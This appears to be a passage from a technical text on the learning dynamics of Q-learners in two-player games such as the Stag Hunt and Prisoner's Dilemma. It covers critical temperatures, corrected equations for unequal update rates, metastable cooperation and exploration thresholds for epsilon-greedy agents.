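As the temperature rises, the stag rest point and the border move towards each other until they merge and disappear at a critical temperature. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, find this temperature by requiring that the two sides of the rest-point equation touch without crossing. Here, that requires both the rest-point equation and τ = 3x(1 − x) to hold, which they do at x ≈ 0.878 and τ ≈ 0.321.

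Suppose two agents have learned to hunt stag at τ = 0.1, and an operator gradually raises the temperature to make them explore. At 0.3 they still hunt stag 94% of the time. At 0.33 no rest point near stag exists, and they end up hunting stag only 0.24% of the time. A test of cooperation at 0.3 would have given almost no warning of this drop. If the operator then returns the temperature to 0.1, the stag rest point reappears, but the agents are now far below the border of 0.69 and keep hunting hare.

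The slide is slow just above the critical temperature, however, because the two sides of the equation are still nearly equal around x = 0.87. At τ = 0.33, a pair that starts at 0.938 needs about 17/α steps to fall below 0.69, or about 170 steps at α = 0.1. If the operator lowers the temperature to 0.1 before then, the agents return to stag. A forecast therefore needs the full schedule of temperatures, including how long each one lasts.

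Leonardos and Piliouras explain why the loss is permanent in this kind of game. At very high temperatures, both agents choose between stag and hare at nearly even odds. Against such a partner, stag earns 2.5 on average and hare earns 3, which makes hare the risk-dominant choice. As the temperature falls, the rest point that began near even odds moves continuously down to hare. The stag rest points form a separate branch, entirely above x = 2/3, and lowering the temperature does not move agents from one branch to the other. Garrido-Merchán also lists the risk-dominant outcome as the end point for a related rule, in which agents use Boltzmann choice with a gradually falling temperature.

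Exploration by one agent can be enough to move both agents from stag to hare. Suppose the second agent barely explores and always hunts stag. If the first agent's temperature rises above about 1.44, it hunts stag less than two-thirds of the time, and the second agent does better by switching to hare. When the first agent later stops exploring, it faces a hare hunter and switches too.

Exploration can also move a pair from defection to cooperation. If hunting hare yields 2 instead of 3, stag becomes the risk-dominant choice, and the equations are the same as before with stag and hare swapped. Two hare hunters will then switch to stag if their temperature stays above 0.321 for long enough, and they will keep hunting stag after the temperature falls.

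Leonardos and Piliouras prove that both the gain and the loss can be arbitrarily large. For the loss, they use games in which each agent gets 2M if both cooperate and 2 if both refuse, while a lone refuser gets 2M − 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The advantage of cooperating is still 3y − 2 for every M, so the critical temperature is the same 0.321 as in the Stag Hunt above. With M = 1,000, the collapse reduces each agent's payoff from 2,000 to 2. The larger stakes don't prevent it, because each learner responds only to the difference in payoff between its own two actions.

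They also computed examples. In one, two agents in a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 3, 2, 1.5 and 0 began near mutual stag, increased their exploration until the middle of the run, then reduced it to zero and ended up at hare. In the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the result depended on when and how intensely each agent explored. These computations used the average effect of many rounds between policy changes instead of sampling individual rewards. The examples illustrate what the equation implies but don't test whether ordinary Q-learners follow it.

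### When the equation must settle

A forecast based on rest points is reliable only if the agents reach one. Kianercy and Galstyan prove that two agents with two actions each always do when both temperatures are positive. In the proof, they describe each agent by ln(x/(1 − x)) and follow a small region of starting points. The exploration term shrinks the region's area at a constant rate. A closed loop would enclose an area that does not shrink, so no loop can exist and every path ends at a rest point. In Matching Pennies, for example, paths circle forever under the plain replicator equation, but any amount of exploration makes them spiral in to even odds. Kianercy and Galstyan suspect that the persistent cycles described in an earlier report on such games were actually slow convergence.

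If the two temperatures are equal and the game has only one Nash equilibrium, there is also only one rest point, and it attracts every starting policy. With unequal temperatures, there can be more rest points. Kianercy and Galstyan give an example with one Nash equilibrium, in which one agent has a dominant action and the other wants to coordinate. Over a middle range of temperatures, this game has three rest points, and the extra ones correspond to no Nash equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here cannot have extra rest points. The gain from defecting is always at least 1, which limits how strongly either agent's policy can react to the other's, so the two response curves cross only once at any pair of temperatures.

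The area argument does not extend to games with more actions, because a shrinking volume in four or more dimensions can still contain loops or chaotic paths. Sato and Crutchfield found both in rock-paper-scissors with certain rewards for ties. Leonardos and Piliouras prove convergence for weighted potential games, with any number of agents and actions and a separate exploration rate for each agent. In these games, whenever an agent raises its own payoff by changing its action, a single function called the potential rises in proportion.

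The Prisoner's Dilemma is a potential game. Its potential can be 0 when both agents cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect. The increases match an agent's gain from defecting, which is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. In the Stag Hunt, the potential can be 0 for mutual stag, −1 for a mismatch and 1 for mutual hare. The potential measures each agent's incentive to switch, not how well off the agents are, so it can be highest at the outcome that is worse for both.

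The proof adds each agent's entropy, multiplied by its temperature, to the potential and shows that this sum rises along every path except at a quantal response equilibrium. Since the sum has an upper limit, the agents must approach a set of such equilibria. The theorem does not identify which one, so forecasting the Stag Hunt still requires knowing the starting point and the temperatures.

Outside these classes, agents can still converge if they explore enough, but how much they need to explore depends on who interacts with whom. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) simulated Q-learning on random networks and recorded the lowest exploration rate at which all 50 runs converged. Dense networks needed substantially more exploration than sparse ones, where the required rate stayed low even with many agents. More exploration also moves the quantal response equilibrium further from any Nash equilibrium,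 so agents in a dense network may settle only at an exploration rate that makes their behaviour largely random.

Some such compromise may be unavoidable. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, studied replicator equations in which agents respond to a filtered history of payoffs instead of only the current ones. They found that some games have isolated mixed equilibria that no rule in a broad family of this kind can stabilize while keeping every Nash equilibrium as a rest point. If Nash equilibria don't have to be rest points, a modified rule can stabilize a quantal response equilibrium in any game with smooth payoffs, but only for agents that start close enough to it.

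### An algorithm built to fit its equation

The convergence theorems describe the equation. To carry them over to learning agents, one also has to prove that the agents follow it, and the derivation above replaced every sampled reward with its average. Bauer and colleagues avoid this gap by starting from the equation they want and designing an algorithm that provably follows it. Their mutation-bias learning keeps no Q-values. It is Cross learning with a small pull towards a fixed reference policy c, in which every action has positive probability. After taking action j and receiving reward r, the agent makes these changes:

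xⱼ ← xⱼ + α r (1 − xⱼ) + α M (cⱼ − xⱼ)

xᵢ ← xᵢ − α r xᵢ + α M (cᵢ − xᵢ), for every other action i

M sets the strength of the pull. Averaging over the agents' random choices, as in the derivation for Cross learning, gives the replicator-mutator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ] + M (cᵢ − xᵢ)

The last term serves the same purpose as the entropy term but has a simpler form. It equals Mcᵢ when xᵢ = 0, so an action that has disappeared comes back. This prevents the permanent lock-in that occurs in Cross learning with a fixed step size. When an action's probability reaches 1, the reward no longer changes the policy, so this term lowers that probability in the next round. Mutual cooperation reached by luck can therefore no longer last forever.

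Bauer and colleagues prove the same finite-time guarantee for this rule as for Cross learning, including for agents that see only their sampled rewards. They had shown earlier that adding mutation does not destabilize an equilibrium that is stable under the replicator equation, so the forecast for the Prisoner's Dilemma is still defection with a little noise. With the payoffs used here, M = 0.05 and an even reference policy, the rest point is at a 2.4% probability of cooperating. As with Boltzmann exploration, this remaining cooperation comes from the algorithm's design and is not evidence that the agents tend to cooperate.

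The gain in rigour matters more in games without a stable pure outcome. Bauer and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, and in a wider class called stable games, suitable choices of M and α bring the learners as close to a Nash equilibrium as desired. The learners return there infinitely often, though they may move away in between. Weaker mutation makes the result more accurate but slows learning.

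Bauer and colleagues compared the algorithm with three others: frequency-adjusted Q-learning, a variant designed to match the selection-mutation equation; WoLF-PHC, which changes its policy faster when it is losing; and a version of their method that uses Boltzmann choice. All four approached the equilibrium in Matching Pennies and three-action rock-paper-scissors. In a nine-action version, only the algorithm with the proof did so reliably, in about 900,000 steps. Bauer and colleagues allow that the others might work with different settings, but without an equation that provably applies, there is little to guide the search for those settings. In a three-player version of Matching Pennies, all four algorithms failed and appeared to circle the equilibrium. The replicator-mutator equation predicts this failure for mutation-bias learning, because the equilibrium is unstable when mutation is weak.

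The proof does not carry over to the Boltzmann version. Boltzmann choice can turn a change in a Q-value into a much larger change in policy, which adds variance that the proof cannot control. The selection-mutation equation is therefore still an approximation for Q-learning, and one has to check its accuracy for the particular algorithm and settings.

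## Checking that the equation matches the algorithm

The selection-mutation equation updates every Q-value at each step, while ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the action taken. This mismatch matters most when an agent strongly favours one action. For example, if an agent with a learning rate of 0.01 defects 99% of the time, then in 10,000 rounds it updates its estimate for defecting about 9,900 times and its estimate for cooperating about 100 times. Even if the true value of cooperating stays fixed, those 100 updates move the estimate only 63% of the way there.

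Kaisers and Tuyls traced the mismatch to these unequal update frequencies in 2010, seven years after Tuyls had helped to derive the equation. Averaging the ordinary Q-learning rule over the agent's own choices shows what the derivation left out:

dQᵢ/dt = α xᵢ [ rᵢ + γ max Q − Qᵢ ]

The new factor, xᵢ, is the probability that the agent takes action i and so updates Qᵢ. The rest points stay the same because xᵢ is positive, so each product is zero only when its bracket is zero. But xᵢ changes how fast each estimate moves, which changes the path the agents follow, how long they take, and sometimes whether they reach the rest point.

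The standard equation also leaves out the level of the Q-values. Hu and colleagues point out that two agents with the same policy but different Q-values can develop different policies even if they take the same action and earn the same reward. Suppose one agent values both actions at 0 and another values both at 10, with τ = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0. Each cooperates half the time. If both now cooperate and receive 3, the first agent's estimate for cooperating rises to 0.3, so it cooperates with probability 57% in the next round. The second agent's estimate falls to 9.3, so its probability falls to 33%. The selection-mutation equation gives both agents the same path because it tracks only policies.

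These errors can make the forecast wrong about the outcome as well as its timing. Hu and colleagues compared the equation with 100 simulated runs of a large population of Q-learners. When the agents began with varied Q-values, the population ended in a completely different state from the one the equation predicted.

### Changing the algorithm to fit the equation

Kaisers and Tuyls kept the equation and changed the learner. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which uses a scaling that Leslie and Collins had applied in 2005, gives rarely taken actions larger updates. After taking action i, the agent multiplies its learning rate by:

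min(β/xᵢ, 1)

Here β is a small constant. With β = 0.01, an agent that cooperates 5% of the time multiplies its learning rate by 0.2 after cooperating and by about 0.0105 after defecting. Each factor times the probability of its action is 0.01, so the two estimates move at the same average speed, as the equation requires.

The equation does not match the algorithm for very rare actions, because the multiplier cannot exceed 1. At β = 0.01, if the agent cooperates only 0.1% of the time, its estimate for cooperating changes a tenth as fast as its estimate for defecting. A smaller β makes the equation match for rarer actions too, but it slows all learning. Even at β = 0.01, the agent learns at a hundredth of the equation's speed, so a change that takes a few hundred steps in the equation takes tens of thousands of rounds.

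Batch Q-learning is another way to match the equation. The agents keep their policies fixed for K rounds, average the rewards from each action, and update the Q-value of every action they took. This is ordinary Q-learning when K = 1. If K is very large, the batch includes every action, so every Q-value changes at each update.

Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, tested how large K has to be for agents to follow the deterministic equation. In one test, a single agent chose between a safe action and a risky one that paid more but could cause its surroundings to collapse. The equation led to almost completely safe play. Over 100 policy updates, agents with K = 50 did not learn to play safe before a collapse. With K = 500 they learned to do so but took a different path from the equation's, and with K = 5,000 they followed it almost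 perfectly. A two-agent version gave similar results, except that agents with K = 500 also matched the equation well.

The sampling error in the average rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so increasing the batch from 50 rounds to 5,000 makes it ten times smaller. The estimates of future value improved more slowly in all of Barfuss's tests. Accuracy also mattered more when the equation led to a repeating loop than to a rest point, because small errors accumulate along a loop. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* reports good agreement for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds.

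Even a batch of that size can miss a rare action. If an agent cooperates with probability 0.001, it has a 37% chance of never cooperating in 1,000 rounds, which would leave its estimate for cooperating unchanged. Batches also require many rounds of play. With K = 5,000, 100 policy updates take 500,000 rounds.

### Changing the equation to fit the algorithm

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, who wrote *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, kept the ordinary algorithm and corrected the equation. Their model moves in discrete steps, and at each step it adds the average change to every Q-value:

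Qᵢ(t + 1) = Qᵢ(t) + α xᵢ(t) [ rᵢ(t) + γ max Q(t) − Qᵢ(t) ]

For two agents with two actions each, the standard equation uses only two numbers, the agents' probabilities of cooperating. These are enough if each agent's two Q-values update at the same speed, because a Boltzmann policy depends only on the gap between them and the term γ max Q cancels out of the change in that gap. If the speeds differ, the term does not cancel, so the change in the gap also depends on how high the Q-values are, and all four Q-values have to be tracked.

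To see the size of this effect, suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with α = 0.01, γ = 0.8 and τ = 1, and both cooperate with probability 0.9. Cooperating then earns 2.7 on average and defecting earns 4.6, and each agent's Q-value is 2.2 higher for cooperating than for defecting. The table gives the average change in one round when the Q-values are centred on 0 or on 25.

| Centre of the Q-values | Values updated | Change in estimate for cooperating | Change in estimate for defecting | Change in cooperation's lead |
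|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both | +0.0248 | +0.0658 | −0.0410 |
| 25 | both | −0.0252 | +0.0158 | −0.0410 |
| 0 | only the action taken | +0.0223 | +0.0066 | +0.0157 |
| 25 | only the action taken | −0.0227 | +0.0016 | −0.0243 |

If the agents update their value estimates for both actions, cooperation declines at the same rate whether the estimates start low or high. If they update only the estimate for the action taken and both estimates start too low, they become more cooperative at first, even though defecting earns 1.9 more. This happens because they cooperate nine times as often as they defect, so the estimate for cooperating rises faster. If both estimates start too high, the estimate for cooperating falls faster for the same reason, which reduces cooperation.

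### Cooperation that lasts for two million rounds

Goll and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma with these settings and with Q-values centred on 0. The standard equation settles within a few hundred steps from any starting policy, with both agents cooperating about 23% of the time, but the learners behaved very differently.

In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48. Within a few hundred rounds they appeared to settle, but not at the predicted rest point. After about 70,000 rounds their behaviour changed abruptly, and their probabilities of cooperating began to rise and fall in a pattern that continued indefinitely.

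In another run, the agents began at 0.9 and 0.7 and appeared to converge on mutual cooperation, which lasted for about two million rounds. Then cooperation broke down, and the agents went through the same unequal phase as the first pair before they began to oscillate. An observer who stopped the run after one million rounds would have concluded that two independent learners had learned to keep cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

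These are single runs, and the timing varies from run to run. The corrected equation reproduces the sequence of phases and their rough duration, but not the exact round at which a phase ends. Goll and colleagues call such phases metastable, meaning the behaviour looks settled for a long time but is not a rest point and eventually ends.

The cooperative phase lasts so long because the agents almost never try defecting. While both agents cooperate, each agent's estimate for cooperating approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. An agent that knew its partner's policy would value defecting at 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. But if a learning agent's estimate for defecting is still 3, left over from early in training, it is 12 below the estimate for cooperating. At that gap, the agent defects about once in 163,000 rounds, and each defection closes only 1% of the remaining distance to 17. The estimate for defecting would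 then take about 1.3 million rounds to reach the estimate for cooperating. This calculation is illustrative, but its result is of the same order as the two million rounds in the run.

Cooperation of this kind gives an agent little protection against a partner that defects. If the partner in this example switched permanently to defection, the agent would lower its estimate for cooperating by only 0.2% each time it was exploited. It would keep cooperating for several hundred rounds, earning nothing, before that estimate fell close to its estimate for defecting.

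### How the agents chase each other

The run that began at 0.5 and 0.48 shows how the oscillations start. All four Q-values begin near zero and rise. Defecting earns more, so the Q-values for defecting rise faster and both agents cooperate less. The second agent started slightly less cooperative, and its probability of cooperating reaches almost zero first.

Goll and colleagues then calculate that, against a partner that nearly always defects, the first agent's estimates approach 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 for defecting and 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4 for cooperating. With a gap of 1, the first agent cooperates about 27% of the time.

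Against a partner that cooperates 27% of the time, the second agent's estimates should approach about 10.4 for defecting and 9.1 for cooperating. If both were accurate, it would cooperate about 22% of the time. But it defects in nearly every round, so its estimate for defecting soon reaches 10.4 while its estimate for cooperating stays far below 9.1. If the estimate for cooperating is still 2, for example, the agent cooperates only about once in 4,400 rounds, and the estimate takes roughly 75,000 rounds to catch up.

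During this phase the second agent exploits the first, earning about 2.1 per round while the first earns about 0.7. Both have the same learning rule and payoffs, and they initially differed only by two percentage points in their probability of cooperating.

As the second agent's estimate for cooperating catches up, it begins to cooperate more. This increases the first agent's rewards, which should raise both of its estimates, but its estimate for defecting rises first because it defects more often than it cooperates. Its probability of cooperating then falls almost to zero, which lowers the value of both actions for the second agent. The second agent's estimate for defecting drops quickly because it updates that one most. This narrows the gap between its two estimates and makes it cooperate still more. The agents have exchanged roles, and the process repeats with a shorter period.

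Researchers call this form of non-stationarity the moving-target problem: by the time a neglected estimate is accurate, the partner's policy has changed again.

### Why a higher discount factor destabilises the rest point

In a one-shot game, the discount factor γ has no obvious strategic role. These agents have no memory, so an action can affect how the partner treats them later only through learning. Some researchers therefore set γ to zero in such games. Others keep it as part of the standard algorithm, and Goll and colleagues interpret it as an agent's belief about the chance that the game will continue. The standard equation gives the same forecast whether or not γ is zero.

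In the corrected equation, whether the rest point is stable depends on γ. Goll and colleagues tested this by calculating how a small disturbance to the four Q-values changes in one step. At temperature τ = 1 and α = 0.01, disturbances die out in a spiral when γ is below about 0.75. Above that value, they spiral outwards until the agents reach a stable loop. This change is called a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. Above about 0.95, the rest point changes type again and the agents move directly away from it instead of spiralling. The effect of γ was different at τ = 0.3 and τ = 10.

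γ matters because a higher value increases the error that arises when an agent updates one estimate long before the other. If a partner becomes ten percentage points more likely to cooperate, the value of defecting rises by 0.4 and the value of cooperating by 0.3 at γ = 0. At γ = 0.8, they rise by 2 and 1.9. The correct gap changes by 0.1 in both cases, but if the agent updates one estimate long before the other, the gap is temporarily wrong by up to 0.4 at γ = 0 and up to 2 at γ = 0.8. The larger error produces a larger change in policy, and the partner then has to adjust to that change.

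In the corrected equation, a pair that starts with exactly equal Q-values reaches the rest point even above the threshold, because nothing in the equation separates the agents. Any difference between them leads to the loop instead. The equal case is therefore a poor guide to an actual run, where the learners soon differ because one happens to cooperate in a round when the other defects. Equal pairs can also take extremely long to reach the rest point. For a pair that starts at 0.9 with Q-values centred on 0, the paper gives the time as 40 million steps in one place and four billion in another, so the correct figure is unclear.

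Whether a run has a long metastable phase depends on the initial Q-values. At γ = 0.8, Goll and colleagues started the Q-values at either 0 or 25, the lowest and highest values the payoffs allow, and ran five pairs from each of several starting policies at both levels. Metastable phases appeared only when the Q-values started at 0, though pairs from both levels ended up oscillating. At γ = 0, where agents ignore the future, the learners settled around the predicted rest point from either level. The standard equation therefore predicted their end point correctly, although it got the path wrong.

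At some discount factors, agents can cooperate for a long time even when their Q-values start high. At γ = 0.97, Goll and colleagues started the corrected equation with a 0.9 probability of cooperating and Q-values near their rest-point level of about 63. Mutual cooperation then lasted longer than any simulation could feasibly run. The Q-value for cooperating rises toward 3/(1 − 0.97) = 100, so far above the Q-value for defecting that the agents practically never defect.

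Whether such cooperation is temporary depends on whether the agents keep exploring. Goll and colleagues hold the temperature fixed, so the agents eventually try every action often enough to learn its value. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) studies memoryless learners in the limit where exploration stops, and gives a formula in the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether they learn to cooperate or defect. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) explains why Boltzmann exploration can favour cooperation in this limit. The chance of trying an action shrinks exponentially with the gap between its Q-value and the best one, so agents that greatly undervalue defection rarely try it often enough to correct the error. A forecast that cooperation must eventually collapse is justified only if exploration continues, and it may be useless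 if the collapse would come after the agents have been retired.

### A checklist for a particular learner

1. Find out which values the agent updates. Some learners also update the actions they did not take, by calculating what each would have earned against the partner's actual move. This requires knowing the payoffs and seeing the move. Xu and Zhao prove that in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and price competition, Q-learners of this kind reach the Nash equilibrium from any start, even without exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, likewise find that two such pricing programs cannot return to high prices once they begin to compete. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a similar result for bidding programs in auctions. The pattern may not extend to games with several equilibria.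 Xu and Zhao cite an auction study by Decarolis and colleagues in which updating every value made bidders compete less.

2. Find out how often each agent updates, and whether the agents update in the same rounds. The equations in this section assume that they do. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) tested what happens when this changes. Two pricing programs first made 100,000 updates at the same time and then switched to updating at different times. After the switch they failed to coordinate on the high price that benefited both. A forecast for agents that learn in lockstep may therefore be wrong for the same agents on separate schedules.

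3. Record the initial Q-values as well as the initial policy, and compare them with the payoffs. Programmers often start all Q-values at zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 5, zero is the lowest possible value, which is the start that produced long cooperation. If an operator subtracts 5 from every payoff, the game has the same equilibria and the same rest-point policies, but zero is now the highest possible value. The agents then behave like those that started at 25.

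4. Check the discount factor together with the learning rate. Xu and Zhao split the Q-learning update into two parts. When an agent takes the action it currently values most, its estimate moves towards the long-run value of the reward at a rate of only α(1 − γ). With α = 0.01, that is 0.002 at γ = 0.8 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. When it takes any other action, the update also pulls that action's estimate towards the highest one at a rate of αγ. If the agents have no memory and the game has a single state, setting γ to zero removes one cause of the mismatch. Goll and colleagues warn that it does not remove every cause, since similar behaviour can arise at γ = 0 in games with more agents.

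5. Look for the mismatch in the logs. The clearest sign is a policy that stays flat while the Q-value of a rarely used action keeps drifting. Goll and colleagues recommend examining every Q-value for this reason, because the policy alone can look settled. It also helps to count how often each agent has recently taken each action, and to compare its estimates with the values implied by its partner's current behaviour.

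Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026) point out in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that random exploration and other noise make single training runs hard to compare, so several runs are necessary. But averaging all the runs can hide exploitation. If the first agent exploits the second in half the runs and the second exploits the first in the other half, the average shows two agents behaving alike. Grouping the runs by which agent cooperates more, and averaging each group separately, would reveal the exploitation. Goll and colleagues grouped their runs by whether the two agents' final probabilities of cooperating added up to more or less than 1, which separates pairs that are still cooperating from the rest.

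If the logs show signs of a metastable phase, one can test for it by making an agent take the neglected action repeatedly while its partner's policy stays fixed. In the earlier example, where the agent valued cooperating at 15 and defecting at 3, about 200 forced defections would raise its estimate for defecting above its estimate for cooperating. The agent would then prefer to defect. This change would take more than a million rounds of ordinary training.

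## Finding when epsilon-greedy learners keep cooperating

Two epsilon-greedy learners can keep cooperating in a game where defection is dominant, and in the equation for their average behaviour this cooperation never ends. This happens even though each learner tries its lower-valued action at a fixed rate, about once in 20 rounds at ε = 0.1, however low its estimate of that action's value. A Boltzmann learner that greatly undervalues defection, by contrast, almost never tries it, which is why the metastable cooperation in the previous section could last for two million rounds.

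### The shared pool

Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* studies two memoryless Q-learners that each have $2 and choose whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally whether or not they contributed. If both contribute, each gets 2g. If only one does, the contributor gets g and the other gets 2 + g. If neither does, each keeps 2.

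A contributor gets back half of what its own money grows to, so contributing costs it 2 − g and gives its partner g. This is the donation game with b = g and c = 2 − g, with 2 added to every payoff. Defecting (keeping the money) is dominant for every g in the range.

In the simulations, ε was 0.1, the learning rate was 0.05 and γ was 0.9. All Q-values started above the highest value the payoffs allow. The agents settled on defection only when g was low. At high g, they preferred cooperation for much of the last 20,000 of 100,000 rounds, but with interruptions. At g = 1.8, for example, where each agent gets 3.6 if both cooperate and a lone defector gets 3.8, each agent's estimate for cooperating was usually higher than its estimate for defecting. Occasionally it dropped lower, and both agents defected briefly before returning to cooperation. The agents cannot remember earlier rounds, so these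 defections are not a strategy of punishment.

### An equation that jumps

To explain the cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza use a fluid approximation, an equation in which each Q-value moves by its average change. As with Cross learning, the learners' random path approaches the equation's solution as the updates get smaller. This is guaranteed over any fixed span of time in which neither agent's preferred action changes.

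When an agent's preferred action changes, its probability of cooperating jumps between 95% and 5% (at ε = 0.1), so the equation jumps too. The replicator equation therefore has the wrong form for these learners, because its policies change gradually. The correct equation has four parts, one for each combination of preferred actions, and its direction changes abruptly wherever an agent's two Q-values are equal.

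If both agents start with the same Q-values, the equation keeps them equal, and only two of its parts matter, one where both agents prefer cooperation and one where both prefer defection. A path crosses the boundary between these parts if both point the same way across it, and leaves the boundary if both point away from it. If both point towards it, a path that reaches the boundary slides along it. Filippov's theory of discontinuous equations gives the direction of sliding as a weighted average of the two parts, with weights that keep the path on the boundary. These weights are also the shares of time for which the agents prefer each action.

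This example uses the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, with γ = 0 to keep the arithmetic simple. While both agents prefer cooperation, cooperating earns 0.9 on average and defecting earns 1.9. While both prefer defection, cooperating earns −0.9 and defecting earns 0.1. The table gives the average change in the estimates per round, as a multiple of the learning rate, when all the estimates equal 0.894.

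| Action both agents prefer | Change in estimate for cooperating | Change in estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | +0.006 | +0.050 |
| defect | −0.090 | −0.754 |

While the agents prefer cooperation, the estimate for defecting rises faster than the estimate for cooperating, so they soon switch to defection. Then the estimate for defecting falls about eight times as fast as the estimate for cooperating, so they soon switch back. For both estimates, the rise over 15 rounds of preferring cooperation offsets the fall over one round of preferring defection. The estimates therefore stay around 0.894, and the agents prefer cooperation 15/16 of the time, or about 94%.

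Banchio and Mantegazza call this a pseudo-steady state. The weighted average of the equation's two parts is zero there, although neither part is zero on its own. When learners take steps of finite size, this state appears as the cycles seen in the simulations.

### How joint defection restores cooperation

One cycle has five stages:

1. Both agents prefer cooperation. Each still defects in 5% of rounds because it explores, usually against a cooperator, so its estimate for defecting rises until it passes the estimate for cooperating.
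2. One agent switches to defection first. Its partner now usually cooperates alone, and it updates its estimate for cooperating in almost every round. That estimate soon falls below its estimate for defecting, so the partner switches too.
3. Both agents now defect in most rounds and earn little. Each updates its estimate for defecting in almost every round, so that estimate falls quickly.
4. Each agent tries cooperation in only 5% of rounds, so its estimate for cooperating barely changes. It still mostly reflects the time when the partner cooperated.
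5. The estimate for defecting falls below the estimate for cooperating. Both agents return to cooperation before they have learned how badly cooperating does against a defector.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this process spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but each agent's rewards depend on both agents' actions. Their estimates therefore move together, with correlated errors, and the agents switch actions at nearly the same time.

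The example with b = 2 and c = 1 shows how large these errors are. Each agent cooperates in about 89% of rounds. If its partner's cooperation were unrelated to its own, defecting would earn 1.79 on average and cooperating 0.79, and the agent would learn that defection is better. But its partner cooperates 95% of the time when the agent cooperates and only 45% of the time when it defects, so both actions earn 0.89 on average. An agent that compared the two actions against the same move by its partner would find defection better by exactly 1.

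### The exploration threshold

The correlation also determines how much exploration cooperation can survive. On the boundary, an estimate is at rest only if it equals the average reward the agent actually receives from that action. Let x be the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates, including exploration. An agent defects against a cooperating partner in (ε/2)(1 − ε/2) of all rounds, whichever action the pair currently prefers. Its average reward from defecting is therefore b(ε/2)(1 − ε/2)/(1 − x). Its average reward over all rounds is (b − c)x. If both actions earn the same, these two averages are equal, which gives:

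x(1 − x) = [b/(b − c)] (ε/2)(1 − ε/2)

The left side is never more than 1/4. Two different solutions exist when the right side is less than that, which simplifies to:

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

The larger solution is the stable cooperative state, and the smaller one is unstable. A discount factor above zero raises both estimates equally on the boundary, so it does not affect the threshold.

Geng and colleagues derived the condition in this form in September 2026. Banchio and Mantegazza write it as ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is equivalent because b = g and c = 2 − g. Two later passages in their paper reverse the inequality, but their proposition and Geng and colleagues' derivation both require ε to be below this threshold.

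The share of time for which cooperation is the preferred action is:

w = 1/2 + √[ (b(1 − ε)² − c)/(b − c) ] / [2(1 − ε)]

For b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.29, and the formula gives these results:

| Exploration rate ε | Time for which cooperation is preferred | Rounds in which an agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 76% |
| 0.29 | 56% | 55% |
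| 0.3 | 0% | 15% |

Cooperation declines steadily as ε rises to the threshold, then drops abruptly. The 15% that remains at ε = 0.3 is only random exploration.

Banchio and Mantegazza note that researchers usually set ε to 0.1 or less. At 0.1, the cooperative state exists whenever the benefit is more than about 1.23 times the cost. In the shared pool, it exists for any g above about 1.11, and at g = 1.8 the agents would have to explore in two-thirds of rounds to eliminate it. The benefit b matters for epsilon-greedy learners because a larger b makes their estimate for defecting fall further when both agents defect. It had no effect on how often Boltzmann learners cooperated at their rest point in the donation game.

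The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not a donation game, but balancing the estimates in the same way gives a threshold of about 0.35. At ε = 0.1, the agents prefer cooperation about 94% of the time in this game too.

An early test of epsilon-greedy learners in this game used an exploration rate of ε = 0.4, which is above that threshold. In *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009) derived an equation that allows for the unequal update speeds described in the previous section and compared it with the median of 5,000 simulated runs. Both the equation and the learners ended in defection, as the threshold would suggest, although the threshold calculation does not cover agents that start with different Q-values, as these two did. Because the exploration rate was above the threshold, the result is weak evidence about the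 lower rates that researchers normally use.

### Starting values and unequal learners

Below the threshold, mutual defection is still a stable rest point, so the outcome depends on the starting Q-values. Geng and colleagues work out the basins of attraction for agents that start alike and explore very rarely. Agents that initially prefer cooperation reach the cooperative state. If they initially prefer defection, their estimate for defecting moves quickly towards the long-run value of mutual defection, while their estimate for cooperating hardly changes. They then switch to cooperation if the estimate for cooperating started above that value and keep defecting if it started below.

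In the Prisoner's Dilemma at γ = 0.9, for example, mutual defection has a long-run value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Two agents that prefer defection and value cooperation at 5 will keep defecting. If they value cooperation at 15 instead, they will end up cooperating most of the time.

Programmers often start Q-values high so that the agent tries every action early in training. With epsilon-greedy learners, high starting values also put the pair in the basin of the cooperative state. For the Boltzmann learners in the previous section, low starting values produced long cooperation. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the exploration rule and the starting values.

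The proof for the cooperative state assumes that both agents start with the same Q-values, but the Q-values of actual learners soon differ, as in the previous section. When Banchio and Mantegazza dropped the assumption, the equation became chaotic. The distance between two paths that started almost at the same point grew by about 20 orders of magnitude, and the agents never settled into a steady state on the boundary.

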